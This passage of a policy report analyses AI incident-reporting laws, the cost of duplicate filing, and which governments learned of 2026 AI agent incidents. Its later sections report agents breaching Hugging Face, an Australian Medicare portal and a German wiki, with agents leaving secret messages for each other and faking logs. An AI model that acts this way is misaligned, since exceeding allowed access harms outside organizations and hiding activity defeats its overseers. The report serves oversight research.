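| New York | For health organizations and banks, the duty to send victims a further notice | A report; health organizations must send their federal report within five business days |
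| Virginia | For banks that follow the federal banking rules, the whole breach statute | On the wording of the clause, possibly nothing |

New York's AI clause, with its copying requirement, takes the same approach as the state's breach law. California's breach law, unlike its AI clause, waives almost nothing, so legislators who wanted to fix the AI clause could use that part of the state's Civil Code as a model.

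I know of no study that has tested whether attorneys general overlook more breaches in states with generous clauses. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that breach laws as a whole cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. This supports notifying victims, who can then cancel their cards, but provides very little evidence on whether notifying governments helps.

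A lost copy of a report also matters less for data breaches than it would for AI. If a Virginia bank doesn't report a breach to the state, thousands of its customers still receive letters, and the attorney general can read about it in the newspaper. The state wouldn't learn this way that a model had escaped inside a laboratory, because nobody receives a letter about it.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiation machine is the classic case of related accidents that nobody connected in time. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in Georgia, Ontario, Washington State and Texas, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

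At first, each hospital saw only one strange injury. When the machine burned a patient in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the company told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had heard of earlier injuries. The hospital put the machine back into use, and three weeks later it overdosed a second patient. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out the cause themselves. If the operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, the software could fire the beam at full strength with its safety equipment out of place.

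Before 1990, federal rules required medical device manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 1986 GAO study found that less than one percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. In 1990, Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which requires hospitals to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device.

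Legislators responded to a missed pattern by requiring duplicate reports for the worst cases. But sending reports to more recipients would not have helped much in 1985, because so few were being written. The state AI laws have the same defect, because their injury condition also limits how many reports are written.

The Therac-25's manufacturer also had more of the facts than anyone else and still failed to see, or to admit, what they meant. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company read the reports too. The comparison is weaker on the problem of scattered accidents, because the Therac-25's victims were in different hospitals, whereas a frontier developer runs its own models and should know about all its own accidents. A government could still connect one developer's accident with another's.

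### Firestone tires

In the Firestone case, the facts were split between countries. In the 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tires began to peel off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. Ford started replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999 and later in other countries, including Venezuela. It didn't tell the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), because no law required a company to report a safety campaign abroad.

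Firestone recalled the tires in the United States in August 2000. NHTSA eventually linked them to 271 American deaths.

Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn, after finding that a single national regulator could still lack important information from abroad. Manufacturers must now tell NHTSA within five working days about a recall or similar campaign abroad if they sell the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. They must also regularly send it figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, including deaths in foreign accidents.

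No American AI law has a similar rule. A developer that reports a theft to the EU AI Office doesn't have to tell the states about the report. A state legislature could add such a rule in one sentence, by requiring developers to send the state a copy of any incident report they file with another government. Developers would have nothing new to write, and the state wouldn't have to guess which incidents foreign officials care about.

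But the missing foreign reports were only part of the failure, because NHTSA was also slow to act on a warning it had received. In July 1998, a researcher at the insurer State Farm who had noticed a pattern of claims involving the tires sent the agency a list of 21, and later sent more. NHTSA didn't open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had broadcast the story and the agency had received many complaints.

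### Patterns missed by a single office

The TREAD Act gave NHTSA far more data, and the agency then missed another defect. The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007, a NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were failing to open, but a panel of colleagues decided against it. The agency already had a report in which a Wisconsin state trooper linked an airbag failure to the switch's position. General Motors began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

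General Motors hid a good deal, so NHTSA doesn't deserve all the blame. But the Transportation Department's Inspector General also found serious faults in the office, in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). Manufacturers had wide latitude in choosing which category to report a problem under, the agency analysed the figures poorly, and its first screening of consumer complaints was not thorough. A second office with the same forms and the same analysts would probably have missed the switch too, though one with someone who understood airbags might have read the trooper's report and called General Motors.

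In the case of Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund collapsed in December 2008, the SEC's own offices failed to coordinate. The agency's Inspector General reported in 2009 that it had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992. At one point, staff in Washington and New York were both examining his firm without knowing about each other, until Madoff told the New York team. Separate units within a national AI office could easily make the same mistake. The complaints were tips from outsiders rather than reports Madoff had to file, so the case is better evidence about how offices handle information than about reporting laws.

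Central offices can find a danger from very few reports, although people remember and write more about their disasters. Doctors, parents and manufacturers across the United States report suspected vaccine injuries to a shared system run by the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By 7 July 1999, it had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies who had taken a new rotavirus vaccine, out of about 1.5 million doses. That month, the CDC advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

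Reviewers knew to look for the bowel obstruction because it had appeared in trials before the vaccine's approval. According to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), it had affected 5 of the 10,054 babies who took the vaccine and 1 of the 4,633 who did not, a difference too small to prove anything. When the reports arrived, officials could compare them with the normal rate in babies and with early data from health plans and hospitals.

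An internal-use summary could serve the same purpose as the vaccine trials. If a developer had written in January that its model might learn to switch off logs, the reader would know which odd report to take seriously in March. This works only if the same person sees both documents. Even then, that person would lack the baseline the CDC had. Doctors know roughly how many babies suffer the obstruction without the vaccine, but nobody knows how often frontier models get around their controls, so an official who received four reports could not tell whether that number was unusually high.

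## What duplicate filing costs

Companies that want a single recipient usually cite cost. An extra recipient can cost a developer money in three ways: its lawyers have to learn another set of definitions and deadlines, its staff have to write and send another report, and it can get into legal trouble if its reports don't match. Strictly speaking, only the second is duplicate filing, and it is probably the cheapest of the three.

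Repeated submissions and repeated legal work need different remedies. A shared portal would save a developer from sending the same report five times, but the developer's lawyers would still have to learn every law. Common definitions would save the lawyers time, even if every government kept its own portal.

### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest number in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), in which Trevor Wagener, the trade group's chief economist, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

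About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, lawyers and other professional contractors over ten years. He assumes that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise AI use at these firms by 20 percent. He multiplies the two to get a saving of 3 percent.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will add 1.5 percent to American GDP by 2035, and assumes that the government will collect its usual 17.3 percent of the extra output. In his table, he credits all of that growth to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if state laws survived. In his text, he claims only that adoption would slow and most of the benefit would arrive later. If he had kept the 20 percent assumption from his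 contracts estimate, preemption would account for about $112 billion of the tax revenue.

Wagener calls the estimate conservative because he used the smallest of four growth forecasts, but that does little to make it conservative when he credits preemption with all the growth in that forecast. His November total is also more than double the one he published in May. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the May total at up to $269 billion, made up of $65 billion in savings on contracts and $204 billion in tax revenue. For the November version, he lowered the assumed productivity gain, which reduced the savings, and switched growth forecasts, which increased the revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that the November figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is not an independent estimate.

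Even a sound version of this estimate would be almost no use for judging duplicate reports, because it covers every state law on AI. Wagener worries mainly that a company will have to build one product for California and another for New York, or leave a state altogether. He counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but his data date from 10 July that year, so they leave out the three frontier laws that now require incident reports, which California, New York and Illinois enacted later.

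Two other figures have the same problem. ACT (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That percentage covers all compliance, and the cost of reporting a stolen model doesn't depend on what the model cost to build. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The projection was for the 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, which Colorado has since replaced.

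### CISA's estimate for cyberattack reports

The cost analysis that CISA had to publish with its proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks is a better benchmark. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimates that a company takes 3 hours to prepare a first report and 7.5 hours to prepare an update. At an average of $86.29 an hour in 2022 dollars, a first report costs about $259 and an update about $647.

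For the companies that CISA's rule would cover, learning the rule makes up about 62 percent of the ten-year cost, keeping records 30 percent and writing reports 8 percent. CISA estimates that a lawyer or manager would need 13 hours to read the rule, costing $1,587 per company, plus half an hour a year to check for changes.

These estimates are for a rule that nobody has yet had to follow. MeriTalk reports that concern about compliance costs was one reason for the rule's delays, and that many commenters asked CISA to reduce the burden. CISA believed that letting companies skip duplicate federal reports would save more than it cost the government to arrange, but said it could not yet estimate the savings, which would be the most useful number here.

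### One developer and five recipients

CISA's hour estimates allow a rough calculation for AI filings. Suppose a large developer has two incidents in a year that qualify under every law. For each incident, it sends a first report and one update to Cal OES, DFS, the two Illinois offices and the EU AI Office. It also sends four internal-use summaries to each of the three state offices that take them. CISA gives no estimate for adapting a summary, so the calculation uses its 7.5-hour estimate for an update. Filings to every recipient after the first count as duplicate work.

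CISA's figures for hours and pay are probably too low for a frontier developer, whose outside lawyers and senior engineers might debate the wording of every sentence. The last column therefore assumes ten times as many hours at $1,000 an hour. Both the multiplier and the rate are invented.

| Duplicate work in one year | At CISA's hours and pay | At ten times the hours and $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
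| Incident reports and updates | 84 hours, $7,200 | 840 hours, $840,000 |
| Internal-use summaries | 60 hours, $5,200 | 600 hours, $600,000 |
| Total | 144 hours, $12,400 | 1,440 hours, $1.44 million |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.0025% | 0.29% |

The last row describes a company at the states' revenue threshold, the smallest that has the full set of duties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, even the high figure would be less than 0.01% of revenue.

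The high figure also holds only if nobody reuses any text. But the three states ask for the same four items, and the second Illinois copy should take a few minutes.

Each new state with one office would add 51 hours a year at CISA's rates, or about $4,400. Twenty new states would add about $88,000. On the high assumptions, they would add $10.2 million, bringing the total to about 2.3 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. A company could seriously complain about that cost, though much of it would come from its own choice to rewrite every report from scratch for 23 states.

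### Smaller frontier developers

Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that established companies with large legal departments can cope with a complicated mix of state laws, but start-ups short of capital can't. This is a reasonable objection to state AI laws in general, but few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the office of the bill's author told senators that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

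Supporters of the bill, quoted in the same analysis, say it "would impose no burden on smaller companies". That is true of companies below the computing threshold but not of every company with modest revenue. The California Legislature noted in another analysis that "any frontier model developer" must report incidents. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would owe no internal-use summaries, but its duplicate incident reports would cost the same $7,200, or $840,000 under the high assumptions. The high figure is 1.7 percent of its revenue, though a much smaller share of what it must have spent on training.

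The start-up argument could grow stronger as computing gets cheaper. Training a model with 10^26 operations will cost less, so companies with small legal teams may cross the threshold unless legislators raise it.

### Filing during a crisis

The industry's strongest argument is about timing, which annual totals don't capture. After an escape, the engineers who can explain what the model did are also the people trying to stop it. Three American offices, DFS and the two in Illinois, would want a report within 72 hours. On the high assumptions, the two duplicate reports would take 60 hours of work, enough to occupy two or three people for those three days. On CISA's figure, they would take six hours.

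The deadlines don't conflict, since no government forbids a developer to file early. A developer could write one report for the shortest deadline and send it to every office, so California's 15-day deadline need not add work. It is harder to decide whether the event qualifies under each law and when each deadline started. If the laws define an incident differently, lawyers have to make those decisions several times while the facts are still changing. A developer could avoid most of this work by reporting any serious escape to every office, whether or not each law required it, but lawyers rarely advise clients to volunteer information to a regulator.

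### How far the state laws diverge

The extra work depends on how many differences there are between the laws. CCIA predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", until AI adoption slowed drastically. Phillips-Robins and Singer answered in February 2026 that frontier developers were not yet facing the heavy extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected, because New York had copied much of California's text.

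Morrison Foerster's legal alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical public frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write each once. Illinois has since copied the incident definitions too.

However, some of the remaining differences involve more work than an incident report. To register in New York, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it and certain former owners from the previous five years. For a company with many investors, compiling that list could easily take longer than writing a one-page report about an escaped model. Illinois's annual audits will probably cost far more than either. Neither the registration nor the audit duplicates anything California requires, so a shared incident form would not reduce this work.

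The similarity was also a political choice that legislators can reverse. New York's original bill required broader incident reporting and set fines of up to $30 million. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that Governor Hochul negotiated it closer to California's law. California may now widen its own definition of an incident. If New York and Illinois don't follow, developers will have to apply two definitions to every event.

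So Phillips-Robins and Singer are right about the current laws, and CCIA's forecast has not come true for this kind of law. Duplicate filing costs little because New York and Illinois copied California's law, but the drawback is that they also copied its injury condition.

### Accounts that don't match

Suppose a developer tells New York on the third day that its model may have disabled its own logs to avoid monitoring, then tells California on the fifteenth day that the logs failed because of a software fault. Both statements may be honest, since the engineers learned more in between, but the company may have to prove that if an official compares the reports.

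California's maximum fine for a false statement is $1 million, about the cost of 80 years of duplicate filing at CISA's rates. A careful company should rarely have to pay it because there is an exception for good faith, but it will still pay lawyers to check every report against the others.

Some of this cost benefits the public, because filing with several governments discourages a developer from giving an alarming account to one and a reassuring account to another. The cheapest way for a company to protect itself is to send every office the same text and updates. This is harder only when the governments ask different questions.

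The reports could also end up in court. The state laws exempt them from public-records requests, which stops a journalist from obtaining them but doesn't by itself stop an injured person's lawyer from asking a judge for them. CISA's proposed rule would go further by barring anyone from using a company's report, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence against the company. It wouldn't protect the underlying facts or a technical investigation that the company carried out for its own purposes.

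Governments at every level also could not regulate or punish a company based on information they had only from its CISA report. A separate report to another agency falls outside this protection, even if that agency later shares it with CISA. Under this design, a company that makes an extra filing therefore loses some legal protection, in addition to the few hours the filing takes.

The proposed rule makes two exceptions. Regulators may use the reports to help develop or carry out rules on the security of information systems. A regulator may also use a report for enforcement if it lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. This second exception gives regulators, including state ones, a reason to give up their own forms. A federal AI law could offer states the same bargain by letting them use the federal report to enforce their own laws if they accept it in place of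 a state report.

### Paying people to read the reports

Duplicate filing may cost governments more than it costs developers. In August 2025, when SB 53 still directed incident reports to California's Attorney General, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff. It put the cost at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, according to California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The staff would also have investigated violations and enforced the law. The estimate covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus some money for outside consultants, but no permanent specialist in how AI models behave.

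The legislature then moved the reports to Cal OES, but in September the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated the Justice Department's figures and gave none for Cal OES. An office with technical expertise would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that a proposed state AI commission with its own technical experts would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, though that commission would have had far wider duties, including certifying evaluators and issuing emergency orders.

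Most of these costs don't depend on the number of reports. CISA expects to spend $115.9 million a year on its program, or about $4,400 for each report it receives, and says that much of the technology would cost the same with fewer reports. AI offices would receive very few. If five large developers each filed as many documents as the one in the calculation, a state office would get 40 a year, which comes to $50,000 per document at the Justice Department's figure of $2 million a year.

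Large developers will fund New York's office themselves, each paying a share of its costs, according to Morrison Foerster. If the office cost $2 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $400,000, about 32 times the calculated cost of its duplicate filings at CISA's rates. A company worried about cost should therefore care more about how many separate offices it has to fund than about the extra form.

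Several governments could share a team of engineers while keeping their own files and power to act. This would save money and might be the only way for a small state to get expert advice, since people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them. But offices relying on the same engineers would tend to make the same mistakes.

These costs are modest compared with the harm the laws are meant to prevent. On the high assumptions, five developers would spend $7.2 million a year on duplicate work, and two extra state offices at $2 million each would bring the annual total to $11.2 million. That would be worth paying if the extra recipients prevented one $1 billion accident about every 90 years. If each extra office instead cost $20 million because it hired enough experts, the recipients would have to prevent one about every 21 years. There is not yet any record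 to show whether they would.

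## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 offer limited evidence of which governments hear about an accident and how quickly. In six publicly known cases, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached or misused other organizations' systems without permission. The European Commission heard about two of the cases before the public did. Australia did not learn for twelve weeks that an agent had got into one of its government websites.

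| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Governments known to have been told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | European Commission, before the announcement |
| Google, a test that reached outside systems | May | By September | September | Unclear |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September |
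| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia, 10 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | By 21 July | 16 July | European Commission, apparently before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July |
| Meta, a test that reached outside systems | Unclear | By 5 August | 5 August | Unclear |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and the dates for the wiki come from ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

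Governments may have known more than the table shows. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, and a company can tell CAISI, CISA or the FBI about an incident without saying so publicly. A company may therefore have told someone even where the entry is "unclear".

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected the breach on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

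It is hard to judge whether OpenAI could have warned anyone sooner. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside investigators it invited, from METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, which ruled out most of the law's triggers. The remaining trigger was deception, and whether the attack met it is less obvious than Snow made it sound.

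According to METR, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. California exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply. The case would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR published its findings about two weeks after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about the logs.

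Cal OES did not change its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statement describes the statute fairly, but "cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" is a strange description of an attack by about 700 AI agents that their developer had failed to contain.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

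### Applying the two definitions to each case

The FRONTIER Act does not require an injury, so it would probably have covered more of these cases than California's law did, though some are unclear.

| Case | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Probably |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably |
| OpenAI, German wiki | No, according to Mission Local | Probably |
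| Anthropic, three organizations | No, according to Mission Local | Arguable |
| Meta | No, according to Mission Local | Arguable |
| Google | Probably not | Arguable |

The last three are arguable because the tests were set up wrongly. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack practice targets in an isolated environment, but it had been left connected to the internet by mistake, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anthropic said its models had not deliberately tried to escape. A developer in this position could claim that it had lost control of the test rather than the model.

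Some outside experts would accept a version of that argument even for OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the Hugging Face attack a "loss of human control", because the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them with the access it had provided. Her objection is useful for engineering because it directs attention to the faulty test. But if the law defined loss of control her way, a developer could avoid reporting an attack by showing that it had given its model bad instructions. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, whatever the reason.

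OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 comes close to this. Its wording on breached security and exposed confidential information fits the Hugging Face attack, and probably the Medicare breach, in which the agent retrieved some non-public data. The wording fits the German wiki incident poorly, because much of what the agents did there was edit pages on a collaborative site.

It is also uncertain which of the four companies SB 53 covered at the time. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models from Anthropic, Google and Meta may well have passed the computing threshold by the summer, but outsiders can only estimate how much computing a company has used. Under either law, an official asking why a company had not reported an incident would first have to establish that the law covered the company.

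### The Medicare breach

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health program. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the government says the agent saw no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November.

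The documents put the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, apparently in error.) The delay had three parts, each with a different cause:

| Period, in Australian dates | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it, 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI |
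| From then until OpenAI emailed the government, 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline |
| From the email until it reached the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, 19 September | 9 days | A recipient that expected such reports |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. A reporting law can do little to shorten that part of the delay, because its deadline starts only when the developer has some reason to believe an incident has occurred.

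The 29 days are harder to excuse. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department by about 15 August. But the bill sends reports only to one American office, so the organization that most needed the warning, which was in Canberra, would still have depended on OpenAI or Commerce to pass it on.

The number of recipients could have affected only the last nine days. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff noticed it the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, that evening and took the portal offline half an hour later.

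Nobody had told Australia's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved it. The agency's security chief answered that it had not, and the staff member suggested involving the institute early the next week "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Australia had several offices interested in the report but no obvious place to send it. A well-known address for AI incidents would have solved most of that problem. It would have worked equally well whether one office read the messages or software copied them to five offices.

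Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. A separate taskforce is reviewing how the government handles such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and parliament held a hearing on 6 October. Albanese's criticism was political, and OpenAI may have broken no Australian rule by waiting. A briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September said the breach had no regulatory implications.

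The government was not eager to publicize the breach either. The same day, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent.

### Notices to the European Commission

The Commission heard about more of the cases than any other government body known to have received notices, but the companies told it in different ways.

On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The official did not give the dates. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

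OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki. Thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site as a noticeboard, and four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that the report had arrived but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. OpenAI may have filed the report only after the researchers discovered the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had caught the activity through its own monitoring.

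OpenAI filed no formal report on a third case, which involved the RubyGems code repository. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the lack of a report as a breach of the rules in its headline, but concedes in the article that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

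Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covered the summer's incidents. One difficulty, according to The Next Web, is that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been released. The Commission could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. If the next attack involves only unreleased models, the AI Office may have to rely on the company's goodwill again.

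### The pattern before July

At least one government body, the Commission, knew about two companies' cases before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, though it may have known about both for only a few hours. Its AI enforcement unit had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

By then it was too late to prevent most of the incidents. Four of the six, from three developers, had begun before the attack on Hugging Face started on 9 July: at least one of Anthropic's, Google's test, the German wiki and the Medicare breach. An office with prompt reports of all four might have noticed that agents inside AI companies were reaching real outside systems, and warned every developer to check its test environments. This resembles the invented example of four escapes and three offices, except that here someone would first have had to file the reports.

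A single national office would not have changed this under California's definition, because it would have received no reports. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition and 72-hour deadline, it would have received OpenAI's report on Hugging Face by about 24 July and, if Anthropic's case qualified, Anthropic's report around the end of the month. Both companies disclosed their incidents publicly at roughly those times, so the office would have learned of them a few days earlier at most, unless Anthropic had known about its own case for much longer than is publicly known.

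These cases also do not support the argument that filing with several governments prevents any one of them from seeing the pattern. All four developers have their headquarters in California, and SB 53's reporting duty has no geographic limit, so with a wider definition Cal OES could have received all of these reports. New York, Illinois or the Commerce Department might have caught something that Cal OES missed, but Cal OES would not have needed them to get a complete set of reports.

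Earlier discovery would have made the biggest difference. If each developer had recognized its own incident within a week and been required to report it, a single office in Sacramento or Washington could have had at least two reports from two companies by June. Under the same requirement but with the actual dates of discovery, it might have had none until late July. A duty to report suspected incidents might have applied to OpenAI's irregular activity in May. Whether that activity was serious enough depends on what OpenAI saw at the time, which the outside investigators did not examine.

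#### The shared contractor

Meta's and Google's cases both involved a testing company called Irregular, and Anthropic attributed its own incident to a misunderstanding with the same firm, according to Tabu's *Comisia Europeană intervine după incidentele cu inteligența artificială*. Irregular may therefore have been able to connect these cases before any government could.

This doesn't establish that Irregular was at fault. Few companies can test the hacking skills of frontier models, so several developers are likely to hire the same one, and it would be involved in several incidents even if it made no more mistakes than anyone else. To judge whether it was at fault, an official would need to know how many tests it had run without trouble.

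But an official would first need to know that the contractor was involved, and the state incident reports might not show this because none of the three states asks who ran a test. One office could hold reports from Anthropic, Google and Meta and still miss the connection if the companies left out the contractor's name. Asking about contractors on the form would do more to reveal such connections than merging the offices that receive it.

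The reporting duty also falls on developers, not on the companies that test their models. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a problem. A testing company that noticed the same fault at three clients would have to consider its contracts, and probably its confidentiality agreements, before telling a government. A legislature could require evaluators to report unauthorized access to outside systems, which would provide a second account of the event besides the developer's.

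### Later demands for information

Governments learned much of what they know by asking. In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania has no frontier reporting law, but its attorney general could have opted in to receive the report automatically under the FRONTIER Act. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation that covers several AI developers.

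The EU AI Office had more power to enforce its requests. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and model monitoring, and a company that answers it with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a news report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026).

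California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office was therefore following an attack that another California office did not consider reportable.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. These claims let him pursue OpenAI over an incident that Cal OES had placed outside SB 53. He also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears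 to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The new Democratic majorities in Congress may ask more questions. Their oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and the House's new AI caucus intends to assess the causes of serious incidents as they happen, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, which are less reliable than a legal right to receive reports.

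### Incidents missing from the public record

According to California's complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. If the complaint is right, at least two-thirds of the company's known incidents were missing from the public record in November. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but the public cannot check whether they were.

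The six cases in the table are therefore a poor sample. Half of them are OpenAI's, which could mean that it has the weakest controls, runs the most tests or searched its old records most thoroughly. A company that never reviewed its logs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than one that did. OpenAI has since promised to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, so its count may rise for reasons unrelated to how its models behave.

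The six cases also barely tested the states' reporting procedures. None is known to have injured anyone or involved stolen model weights, and New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of incident reports would not settle the question, because a developer that followed the law perfectly might have had none to file.
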